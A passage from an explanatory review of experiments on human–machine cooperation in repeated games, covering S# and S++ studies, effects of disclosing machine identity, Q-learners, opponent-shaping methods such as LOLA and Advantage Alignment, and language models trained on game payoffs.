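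The pool also limits comparison with newer systems because it contains no large neural networks, and its learners mostly keep simple tables or counts of what has happened. First place among these 25 algorithms is strong evidence that satisficing with a shortlist was a better approach than the established alternatives in small games with known payoffs. It doesn't show how S++ would do against a system that can recognise its strategy and plan around it. Bully takes the larger share from S++ in Chicken by refusing to yield, so even a fairly simple partner can exploit it.

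## Experiments in which people played the algorithm

S++ did well against other algorithms, but people might respond differently to a partner that opens by demanding the larger share. Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with people in four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, with no messages between players. These pairs reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. In a game where only one of the four outcomes counts as mutual cooperation, two players choosing at random would reach it in 25% of rounds.

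People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues report that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with one another. Two copies of S++ did learn to cooperate, so the games didn't prevent it. The lack of communication may have been part of the problem, because a person who sees S++ defect can't easily tell whether it is punishing them or trying to exploit them.

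### What messages changed

This was the first of three studies with people, which together involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. The second covered games with several moves per round, including the Block Game, and used an early version of S# that sent messages but didn't respond to the ones it received. When this version played the Block Game with people, it earned substantially more if it could send messages. People who played each other also earned substantially more if they could send messages. Because this version didn't respond to its partners' messages, its gain probably came from the messages it sent. The result is an average payoff, so it doesn't show how often either side did what it said it would do.

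In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and with the full version of S#. The interface hid who the partner was. In some sessions the players could send messages, and people chose theirs from the same list of speech acts, including threats, that S# used.

Messages doubled the share of rounds spent in mutual cooperation, both when two people played each other and when a person played S#, partly because pairs established cooperation sooner. But two copies of S# that could exchange messages still cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

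A person paired with S# reached mutual cooperation about as often as a person paired with another person. News coverage sometimes blurred the difference between this result and the results for two machines playing each other. GovCIO Media's *No Lie*, for example, reported that machines mostly outperformed people at finding compromises, which is true only of two machines playing each other.

Even the claim that S# was roughly as good a partner as a person is uncertain, because the analysis of how fast cooperation began and whether it lasted included only 36 pairs for each kind of pairing that involved a person. If half of 36 pairs kept cooperating, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. A moderate difference between S# and human partners could easily go unnoticed.

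Participants also rated how intelligent their partner was, how clear its intentions were and how useful the communication was. Crandall and colleagues detected no significant difference between S# and people in these ratings, or in how often participants judged each to be human. However, S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

### How often people lied, and what honesty might have changed

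Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between human pairs and S# pairs to two human habits. Many people deviated after consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, and those who did almost always earned less as a result. A sizable share of participants also broke some of their verbal commitments.

They compare the broken commitments with the results of *I'm Just a Soul Whose Intentions Are Good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), which studied communication in repeated games with random errors. Most messages in those experiments were honest, but most participants lied at least once. The second result counts people rather than messages, as does Crandall's figure of about half, so a partner who believed every message could still have been right most of the time.

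Crandall and colleagues then used the recorded games to estimate how many rounds could have ended in mutual cooperation if every person had stayed loyal and kept every commitment, with all other behavior unchanged. They estimated that human pairs could have done nearly as well, on average, as two copies of S#.

The ten-round log used earlier illustrates such a calculation. A defected in round 6 and both players defected in round 7, although both had proposed cooperation in those rounds. If they had kept to those proposals, they would have both cooperated in 8 rounds instead of 6. The first two rounds would not have changed, because B made no proposal in either.

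The estimate's weak point is its assumption that everything else stays the same. A player can be honest by changing the action to fit the message or by changing the message to fit the action, and the estimate assumes the first. If A had instead announced in round 6 that it was about to defect, B might have defected too, and the pair would have had no more mutual cooperation than before. Some participants who broke promises presumably wanted the extra points, and if they had been unable to lie, they might have stayed silent or openly demanded the larger share.

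Keeping one promise can also change later rounds. In round 1, A proposed cooperation and both players defected. If A had kept its word, it would have received nothing while B received 5. A person treated like that might stop proposing cooperation, and the pair might never reach the cooperative rounds assumed in the estimate.

The assumption could also make the estimate too low. If people learned that their partners always kept their promises, they might accept proposals sooner and start cooperating earlier. The estimate leaves this out because it holds fixed how quickly people come to trust each other. The estimate is therefore a reasonable indication that broken promises and disloyalty hurt human pairs a lot, but only an experiment that held people to their promises could measure how much.

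Crandall and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about this themselves. In the preprint, they wrote that honest and loyal human pairs "would have performed nearly as well" as pairs of S#. In the published paper, they changed "would" to "could" and added the condition that all other behavior stayed the same. In a statement to the press quoted by GovCIO Media, Crandall left out both the condition and the word "nearly".

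### What the machine's words add

The final S# study compared talking with silence, but S# can talk in many ways. Oudah and colleagues varied the machine's messages separately from its actions. They recruited 96 people at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi. Half played against S# and half against EEE#, which chooses among the same experts using the EEE rule from the tournament and has the same ability to send and respond to messages.

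Each participant played four games, each against a different "persona". The personas made the same kinds of proposals, such as "Let's always play" followed by a pair of actions, but differed in how they said everything else. An announcement of punishment, for example, took these forms:

| Persona | Manner | Announcement of a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Carnegie** | Praises the partner and avoids criticism | "in the next round comes the expected penalty" |
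| **Spock** | States facts without emotion | "I will punish u for this." |
| **Biff** | Insults and blames the partner | "u will regret having backstabbed me." |
| **Thumper** | Listens but sends no messages | None |

Three of the games were those used in the final S# study. The fourth is called Endless because in every cell of its payoff table, one of the players would do better by switching actions. Mutual cooperation, as defined here, gives one player in Endless 67 points a round and the other 100, so the player with 67 has to accept a lasting inequality.

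Oudah and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were playing a person or a machine. Participants earned money in proportion to their points, typically $15 to $25 in total, and rated each partner after the game.

Whichever algorithm chose its actions, the silent persona, Thumper, earned less and received less cooperation than each of the three talking personas (p < 0.001), including the insulting Biff. Politeness seemed to add little, since the polite Carnegie and the factual Spock performed about equally well on every measure.

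The algorithm's strategy also affected its earnings, and S# earned more than EEE# with each of the three talking personas. After a partner exploited them, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time and EEE# 27% of the time. Oudah and colleagues conclude that people had to cooperate with S# to earn a lot, but could often exploit EEE# without being punished.

This success came partly at the participants' expense, since they earned less with S# than with EEE# (p < 0.001). Yet when S# spoke as Carnegie or Spock, participants rated its character as highly as EEE#'s and were as willing to play with it again. When S# used Biff's insults or stayed silent, it scored poorly on both measures. A polite or factual manner may have kept people on good terms with a tougher partner.

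Oudah and colleagues ran a second study with 48 people at BYU to find out which part of the talk was responsible. They compared the usual S#-Carnegie with three versions that could neither state plans nor understand their partner's proposals. One was still polite, another was rude, and the third was silent.

The usual S#-Carnegie scored highest on every measure of payoffs, cooperation and popularity. The polite version without plans and proposals was statistically indistinguishable from the silent one, although people still liked it better than the rude one. Participants also said they understood S#-Carnegie's intentions better than any of the others' (p < 0.001). Exchanging plans therefore seems to explain most of the benefit of talking. The study doesn't show whether stating plans or listening to proposals mattered more, because each of the limited versions lacked both.

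All the talking versions of S# in these studies drew their plans from the same truthful mechanism, so no participant faced a version that proposed cooperation while planning to defect. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a machine gains from announcing its plans, but they don't measure how much it gains from announcing them honestly. A dishonest version might do better for a few rounds and then worse once people noticed, and whether it would do better overall in a 50-round game is unknown.

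### A robot that says what it wants

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, tested messages in the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game with small cash payoffs. The most profitable fair arrangement is to take turns getting the valuable square blocks. This is risky because the player who gives up the squares first has to trust the other to do the same later. A safer arrangement gives both players a decent set every round but pays less.

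The researchers first observed 20 pairs of people over 15 rounds. The ten pairs that had to stay silent never took turns with the squares. They mostly settled for the safer arrangement and averaged $0.67 each per round. Pairs that could talk freely often took turns from the first round and averaged $1.08. Their conversations show that talking helped them both find the better arrangement and agree to it. In one pair, a player planned to keep taking the squares and gave way only after the partner brought up retaliation and then retaliated.

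Two copies of S#, by contrast, often learned to take turns without messages. They almost never settled for the safer arrangement, because its payoff is below their initial aspiration level. Whiting and colleagues suspected that this difference would cause trouble when S# played a person.

To test this, they had 45 people play against Tibor, a robot arm with a screen for a face, which used S# to choose its blocks. They varied whether Tibor could announce its plans and expectations, and whether it could show emotion and awareness through its face, gaze and comments. The participants could make proposals in every condition, using a fixed list of phrases.

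When Tibor gave neither kind of signal, the pair cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, counting both fair arrangements. In each of the other three conditions, the rate was more than twice as high. Announcing plans had a clear effect on overall cooperation (p = 0.009) and on taking turns (p = 0.003). It also raised both sides' earnings, though not equally:

| Player | Average per round with talk about plans | Average per round without it |
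|---|---|---|
| **A person playing another person** | $1.08 | $0.67 |
| **A person playing Tibor** | $0.76 | $0.46 |
| **Tibor** | $1.04 | $0.76 |

People seem to have done worse with S# than with another person, whether or not S# talked. The comparison is rough because the figures for people playing each other come from a separate experiment with unrestricted conversation. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could announce plans, Tibor proposed that it should always get the squares. People made the equivalent demand in only 4 of those games. These demands could be entirely honest, even though they were unfair.

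The results on emotional signals conflict with the second study by Oudah and colleagues. Friendly talk without plans made little difference in that study, but Tibor's face and comments alone raised overall cooperation compared with no signals (p = 0.007). A physical robot that looks at its partner may have an effect that a computer voice does not. But each condition had only around 11 people, so a larger study is needed to confirm the effect of Tibor's expressions.

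Tibor's plans seem to have been most useful when the person already had the idea of taking turns. In the conditions with some signals, 28 people discussed taking turns, and 23 of their pairs eventually did so. With no signals, eight people proposed it and only three succeeded. Some of the others proposed taking turns but then refused to give up the squares when Tibor was due to get them, so people's broken commitments also led to conflict.

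### What happens when people know the partner is a machine

The S# studies mostly hid the partner's identity, so participants could assume that S# was human without it claiming to be. Staying silent about this is not a lie in the sense used here, because it isn't a statement about plans. But if S# depends on people's mistaken beliefs, its success is less reassuring than its record of keeping promises suggests.

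*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of telling people whether their partner was a person or an algorithm. In the study, 698 people from the United States and Canada played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, about half with another person and the rest with S++. Within each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misinformed the others. Players could not exchange messages, and each game lasted at least 50 rounds.

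People cooperated in 46% of rounds when the partner was really S++ and in 41% when it was really a person. These figures count only the participant's own choices, so they aren't comparable with the earlier rate of mutual cooperation, which counts rounds where both players cooperated. The difference came mainly from later rounds, as cooperation between people declined while people's cooperation with S++ held steady.

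People's beliefs about their partner made a larger difference. Cooperation was about ten percentage points lower when the partner was described as a bot, which was enough to cancel the advantage of S++. When people knew that S++ was a bot, it initially elicited less cooperation than a partner known to be human, and it caught up toward the end only because cooperation between people had fallen.

Ten percentage points amount to five cooperative choices in a 50-round game. In the 0-1-3-5 game, five more defections by people would leave the bot with 15 fewer points if it cooperated in all five rounds, or 20 fewer if it defected in all five. S++ also lowers its aspiration level when it earns less, so the level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, which made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

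The researchers also truthfully told another 190 people that they were playing a bot, but added that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. This advice had essentially no effect. Experience didn't help either, since the gap lasted through all 50 rounds even though the bot's behavior didn't depend on the label.

Disclosure could be a bigger problem for S#, which acts on what its partner says. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Miller in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. If people who know they are playing S# make more proposals they don't intend to keep, S# will waste rounds acting on them and then follow fewer proposals. The rate of broken commitments in the final S# study might therefore have been higher if participants had known their partner was a machine.

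### Distrust or exploitation?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by asking people what they expected and recording what they did. The games had a single round and no messages, so participants had no reason to worry about retaliation.

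In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. They also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Some participants knew that they were playing an AI agent, which Karpus and colleagues had designed to choose as people do. The results were:

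| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but cooperated less with the AI. The difference was largest for the second player in the Trust game. That player already knew that the first player had cooperated, so taking the extra 30 points carried no risk. The difference was small and not statistically significant in the Stag Hunt, where a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too.

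Distrust does not easily explain this pattern. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues also report that participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not the AI.

The evidence that cooperation fell is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where it fell by 13 points in each. Those two drops count as significant only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in one direction. Two-tailed tests would put both right around the usual 5% threshold. But the drops are similar in size to the penalty in the repeated game, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

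The studies disagree about when the penalty appears. Karpus and colleagues found it in single-round games, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, whose games lasted 50 rounds, detected a significant difference only from the second round on. Their players may have held back at first because exploiting a partner at once could ruin a profitable relationship. If so, a machine that retaliates reliably might be exploited less than one that always cooperates, although S++'s retaliation evidently didn't remove the penalty.

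Karpus and colleagues also describe the earlier result as cooperation that "collapses" once people know they are playing a machine. That word is too strong, because cooperation dropped by about ten percentage points and many people kept cooperating after they knew they were playing a bot.

One possible reason for the lack of guilt is that exploiting a machine often seems to hurt nobody. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* tested this in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give the other. People gave almost twice as much to a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings as when they had no information about where the money went. The size of the penalty in a laboratory may therefore depend on whether the instructions say who receives the machine's earnings. People might exploit a negotiating machine less if they know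 who it represents.

### When strategy matters more than identity

The fourth experiment by Whiting and colleagues suggests that in some games, how a machine plays can matter more than whether people think it is a person or a robot. Tibor had cooperated poorly with people when it gave no signals. This could have been because they could see it was a robot or because it played differently from a person. The researchers therefore had ten people play the Block Dilemma in silence against someone who seemed to be an ordinary participant but secretly chose the blocks that S# selected.

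With the disguise, the outcomes closely resembled those with the silent robot, and there was significantly more fighting than between two ordinary players (p = 0.014). People earned about half as much as they did with another person. Since they believed they were playing a person, prejudice against machines can't explain this result. The more likely cause is that S# pushed for the squares or for taking turns, while people wanted a safer arrangement that S# didn't at first consider.

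This result may be consistent with the penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured. Ten participants are too few to reveal a difference of ten percentage points, so identity may have had a smaller effect that this experiment missed. The Block Dilemma also offers a safe compromise that the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks, so differences in strategy have more opportunities to cause conflict.

*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) also found that the type of opponent and its strategy affect people's cooperation. In online experiments with an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximized profit replaced human opponents. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behavior better when they played the profit-maximizing algorithm. People may therefore rely more on the payoffs, and less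 on habits learned with other people, against an opponent that only maximizes profit.

Together, these experiments suggest that deception is helpful but not essential. Tibor was plainly a robot, yet people often cooperated with it once it announced its plans. None of the experiments tested how much disclosure lowers cooperation with a machine that can talk. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied the label without messages, while Whiting and colleagues varied the messages with a robot that everyone could see. An experiment that varied both could show whether honest talk about plans makes up for the ten points lost to disclosure.

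### Closing the gap without deception

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, looked for a way to reduce the penalty by changing the rules of the game. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds, choosing in each round how many tokens to contribute to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token returned only 0.4 tokens to its contributor but 1.6 to the group.

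Every player was a person, but in some groups the researchers told each participant that the other three were machines. This isolates the effect of believing the others are machines, because no real machine's strategy could influence the result. In some groups, players could also pay to reward others after each round, to punish them, or to do either.

People contributed less when they thought that their partners were machines, except when both rewards and punishments were available:

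| What players could do after each round | Estimated shortfall with supposed machines (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, and they saw only the group total** | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| **See each player's contribution** | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| **Give rewards** | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| **Give punishments** | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| **Give either** | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

The last interval includes zero, so Makovi and colleagues found no credible evidence of a penalty under that rule. It also includes shortfalls of up to 2.3 tokens, so a smaller penalty might remain. The interval overlaps with those for all of the other four rules except the one under which players saw only the group total.

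The gap in contributions may have closed partly because people gave less to partners they thought were human. Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens when people thought their partners were machines (p = 0.025). It lowered them by 1 token when people thought their partners were human, though that change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.170). If that decline was real, the closing of the gap overstates how much the combination increased cooperation with supposed machines.

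Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though players punished each other at only 2% to 4% of opportunities. The researchers noticed the pattern after looking at the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

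The result may not carry over directly to S#, which plays with one partner and can reward or punish only through its actions in the game. Players in Makovi and colleagues' experiment had separate tools for responding to one person without changing how much they contributed to the group.

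## Agents trained only on their own reward

S# starts with strategies that people designed, some of which reward cooperation and punish defection, and with messages that match those strategies. A reinforcement learner starts without either. It behaves more or less randomly at first, then adjusts its behavior to raise its reward. If such agents learned to cooperate and tell the truth on their own, programmers would not have to build in either behavior.

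### Why independent learners tend to defect

The simplest method is to let each player learn separately, as if the other were a fixed part of the environment. Suppose two such learners play the 0-1-3-5 game and at first cooperate half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Against this partner, cooperating earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 3, so both learners shift toward defection. Once both defect, a learner that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and has no reason to keep cooperating.

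Each learner updates its strategy as if its partner's strategy were fixed. It therefore doesn't account for the benefit of teaching its partner to cooperate, which it could do by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, demonstrated the problem using agents that remember only the previous round. Each agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, high enough for cooperation to last in equilibrium. At the end of 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners still received almost exactly the payoff from constant defection.

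### Q-learners compared with people

Independent learners do not always defect, however. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, using learning settings from research on pricing algorithms. A Q-learner estimates the total future payoff of each action in each situation. With a memory of one round there are four situations and two actions, so it keeps eight estimates. After each round it updates one of them:

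new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (payoff + *d* × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main comparison. Suppose *d* is 0.9, both players have just defected, and defecting again has the learner's highest estimate, 200. If both defect again and get 25 points each, the new estimate is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × (25 + 0.9 × 200) = 200.75. The formula includes the estimated value of the next situation but not how the partner's strategy might change.

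In these games, mutual defection paid each player 25, and exploiting a cooperator paid 50 and left the victim 12. Kasberger and colleagues varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the discount factor, and trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each combination. Training stopped when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The data on people came partly from earlier experiments and partly from 240 new participants. The share of choices that were cooperative was:

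| Discount factor | Mutual cooperation pays 32: Q-learners / people | Pays 40: Q-learners / people | Pays 48: Q-learners / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| **0.75** | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| **0.90** | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| **0.95** | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 40 and *d* was 0.75. Under permanent punishment, as calculated earlier, cooperation can last in that game if *d* is at least 0.4. The Q-learners almost never cooperated there, although people did in most rounds.

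The result depends partly on how much the algorithms explore at random. With far more random exploration, Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people when *d* was 0.95 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least 40. But when that payoff was only 32, the extra exploration reduced their cooperation from 38% to about 8%.

Much of the Q-learners' cooperation also didn't last from one round to the next. In the most favorable game, with a payoff of 48 and a *d* of 0.95, 64% of them learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift-lose-shift", which means cooperating only after a round in which both players defected. Two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 36.5 points instead of 48. They never cooperate twice in a row, so by the measure in the S# studies they never establish cooperation.

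Kasberger and colleagues explain that if two learners that have been defecting happen to try cooperation at about the same time, both get a higher payoff, which reinforces cooperating after mutual defection. The learners can learn this without learning to cooperate after a cooperative round. Human players mostly used tit-for-tat or permanent punishment instead.

### Learning to influence a partner's learning

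Opponent shaping addresses the flaw in independent learning by accounting for how an agent's actions affect what its partner learns. In Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary learning step, and adjusts its own strategy to do well after that step.

If each player's strategy were a single number, *x* for the agent and *y* for its partner, with expected total payoffs *V*₁ and *V*₂, the partner's learning step would be *η* ∂*V*₂/∂*y*. The LOLA agent would change *x* by

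*s* ∂*V*₁/∂*x* + *sη* (∂*V*₁/∂*y*)(∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y*).

Here *s* and *η* are the sizes of the two players' learning steps. The first term is ordinary learning. In the extra term, ∂*V*₁/∂*y* is how much the agent gains when the partner's strategy changes, and ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y* is how much the agent's strategy changes the direction in which the partner learns. Real strategies consist of many numbers, so the extra term adds up these effects over all of them.

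The 0-1-3-5 game helps show what the extra term does. If the agent cooperates half the time whatever the partner does, the partner earns an average of 1.5 points less by cooperating than by defecting, so it learns to defect. Now suppose the agent cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and 40% of the time after the partner defects. By cooperating, the partner raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by 20 percentage points, which gains the partner 0.6 to 0.8 points. Its net loss from cooperating falls to about 0.8 points.

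If the agent reciprocates even slightly, the partner still learns to defect, but more slowly, which helps the agent. Ordinary learning would miss this benefit, but the extra term accounts for it and so favors reciprocity. As the agent reciprocates more, cooperating eventually gives the partner a higher reward than defecting.

In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for independent learners. The payoffs in that game are negative, but adding 3 to each makes them easier to read without changing the incentives. Mutual cooperation then pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. The average results for different pairs were:

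| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Two independent learners** | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| **Independent learner and LOLA** | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| **Two LOLA agents** | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| **LOLA and an agent that expects its partner to use LOLA** | 1.86 | 1.83 |

An independent learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another independent learner, but the LOLA partner gets the larger share of the reward. When one player tried to shape a LOLA agent's learning, both players did worse than two LOLA agents playing each other. But Foerster and colleagues tested only learners that improve by small steps, and they expected that other search methods might find a weakness.

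LOLA also needs to know the partner's strategy in detail. Foerster and colleagues tested it without this knowledge in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect colored coins on a grid. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's color. When LOLA agents could read each other's settings, about 80% of the coins they took were their own color. When they had to infer those settings from behavior, about 60% were, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

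LOLA also assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself.

### Advantage Alignment

Later methods avoid simulating the partner's learning step. *LOQA* (2024) instead assumes that the partner favors actions in proportion to what it expects them to earn, so an agent can influence the partner by changing what those actions earn. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced this idea to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning.

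An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average for that situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more common. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, *A*₁, with

*A*₁ + *βdHA*₂,

where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage in the same round, *H* is a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and *β* sets the strength of the effect. *H* is positive if the game has been going better than expected for the agent and negative if it has been going worse.

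Suppose the partner in the 0-1-3-5 game is cooperating and the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Counting only the current round, defecting is worth 1 point more than average to the agent and 1.5 points less than average to the partner, and cooperating has the opposite effects. If *βdH* is either 2 or −2, the adjusted advantages are:

| The agent's recent experience | Cooperate | Defect |
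|---|---|---|
| **Ignored, as in ordinary learning** | −1 | 1 |
| **Better than expected** | −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2 | 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2 |
| **Worse than expected** | −1 − 2 × 1.5 = −4 | 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 |

The agent learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect did not exploit them.

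Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term has no effect on players who are already in equilibrium. Constant defection is an equilibrium, so the term can't move two agents away from it once they reach it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a version for more than two agents, which adds up the partners' advantages.

The agent still pursues its own payoff, but training it also requires information about the partner's payoffs. S# needs similar information to work out its compromises.

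### Language models trained on repeated games

Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about human cooperation, so they might resist learning to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not just rely on memorized knowledge of the game. All the models initially earned more than agents that always defect would, but they drifted toward defection as training went on.

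The researchers also designed Trust-and-Split, a game in which players can talk freely. In each round, each player receives a secret rock, paper or scissors hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players' hands and requests become public before the next round.

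If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 points per player. If they tell each other their hands and give all the coins to the winner, the average is 50. The player with the losing hand gets nothing that round, so it has to trust its partner to give up the coins when their positions are reversed.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen agents in three ways: on their own payoff, on the two players' joint payoff, and with Advantage Alignment. They ran each kind of training eight times. The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split were:

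| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Joint payoff** | Joint payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Joint payoff** | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

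Agents trained on the joint payoff cooperated almost perfectly with each other but did worst against a selfish partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated less with each other but were less vulnerable to selfish partners, and they took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. S# likewise takes more from partners who don't resist.

The researchers then tested whether a new learner could exploit a fixed opponent. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to take the larger share against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with low reasoning effort. But it learned to cooperate when its opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. This is a stronger test than one against constant defectors, because the learner could search for a weakness.

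Advantage Alignment is still unreliable. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The agents were tested only with other programs, so the results don't show how they would do with people.

Opponent shaping can be used for exploitation as well as cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which plays a series of games with a learning partner and carries a written summary of past actions from one game to the next. Piche and colleagues report that ShapeLLM agents could steer their opponents into outcomes that left the opponents exploitable.

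### Whether varied partners are enough

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the kind of network that language models use, against a diverse set of partners. The models learned to work out during a game how to respond to their current partner. Weis and colleagues conclude that combining this ability with ordinary reinforcement learning could lead to cooperation without built-in assumptions about how partners learn.

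Other results suggest that varied opponents alone don't guarantee cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained agents against both current and earlier versions of themselves, but every run without the Advantage Alignment term still ended in greedy play. Kasberger and colleagues switched partners within groups of ten Q-learners during training. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless *d* was 0.95 and the reward for mutual cooperation was at least 40. Permanent punishment also replaced win-shift-lose-shift as the main cooperative strategy.

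These studies differ in what their agents can remember. A Q-learner that remembers only one round can't tell a new partner from an old one, while a sequence model can use the whole history of a game. Earlier versions of the same agent may also be too similar for it to learn much from them. Varied partners therefore seem most likely to help when they behave in clearly different ways and the agent can remember enough to tell them apart.

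### Messages learned from scratch

Agents that learn to talk only through reward also face the problem that their symbols mean nothing at first. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), using agents that had to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other agent did. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

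In some versions, the agents could send strings of arbitrary symbols, which committed them to nothing. In others, they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Cao and colleagues trained some agents on their own payoff and others on the joint payoff. The share of the highest possible joint payoff that they achieved was:

| Reward | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
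|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| **Joint payoff** | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took all the items. They negotiated successfully when they could see binding proposals, so they could learn to bargain but not to use cheap talk. Agents with a joint payoff learned to use the symbols, although they already did well without them.

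The selfish agents' symbols had no agreed meaning, so they couldn't be true or false, and the agents were not lying. But the agents had a reason to overstate what they wanted, which gave their partners a reason to ignore them. Cao and colleagues compare their result with Crawford and Sobel's theoretical finding that communication breaks down once the players' interests differ enough. The 2024 survey *Emergent Language* similarly concludes that meaningful communication might emerge in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive ones; the Prisoner's Dilemma lies between the two.

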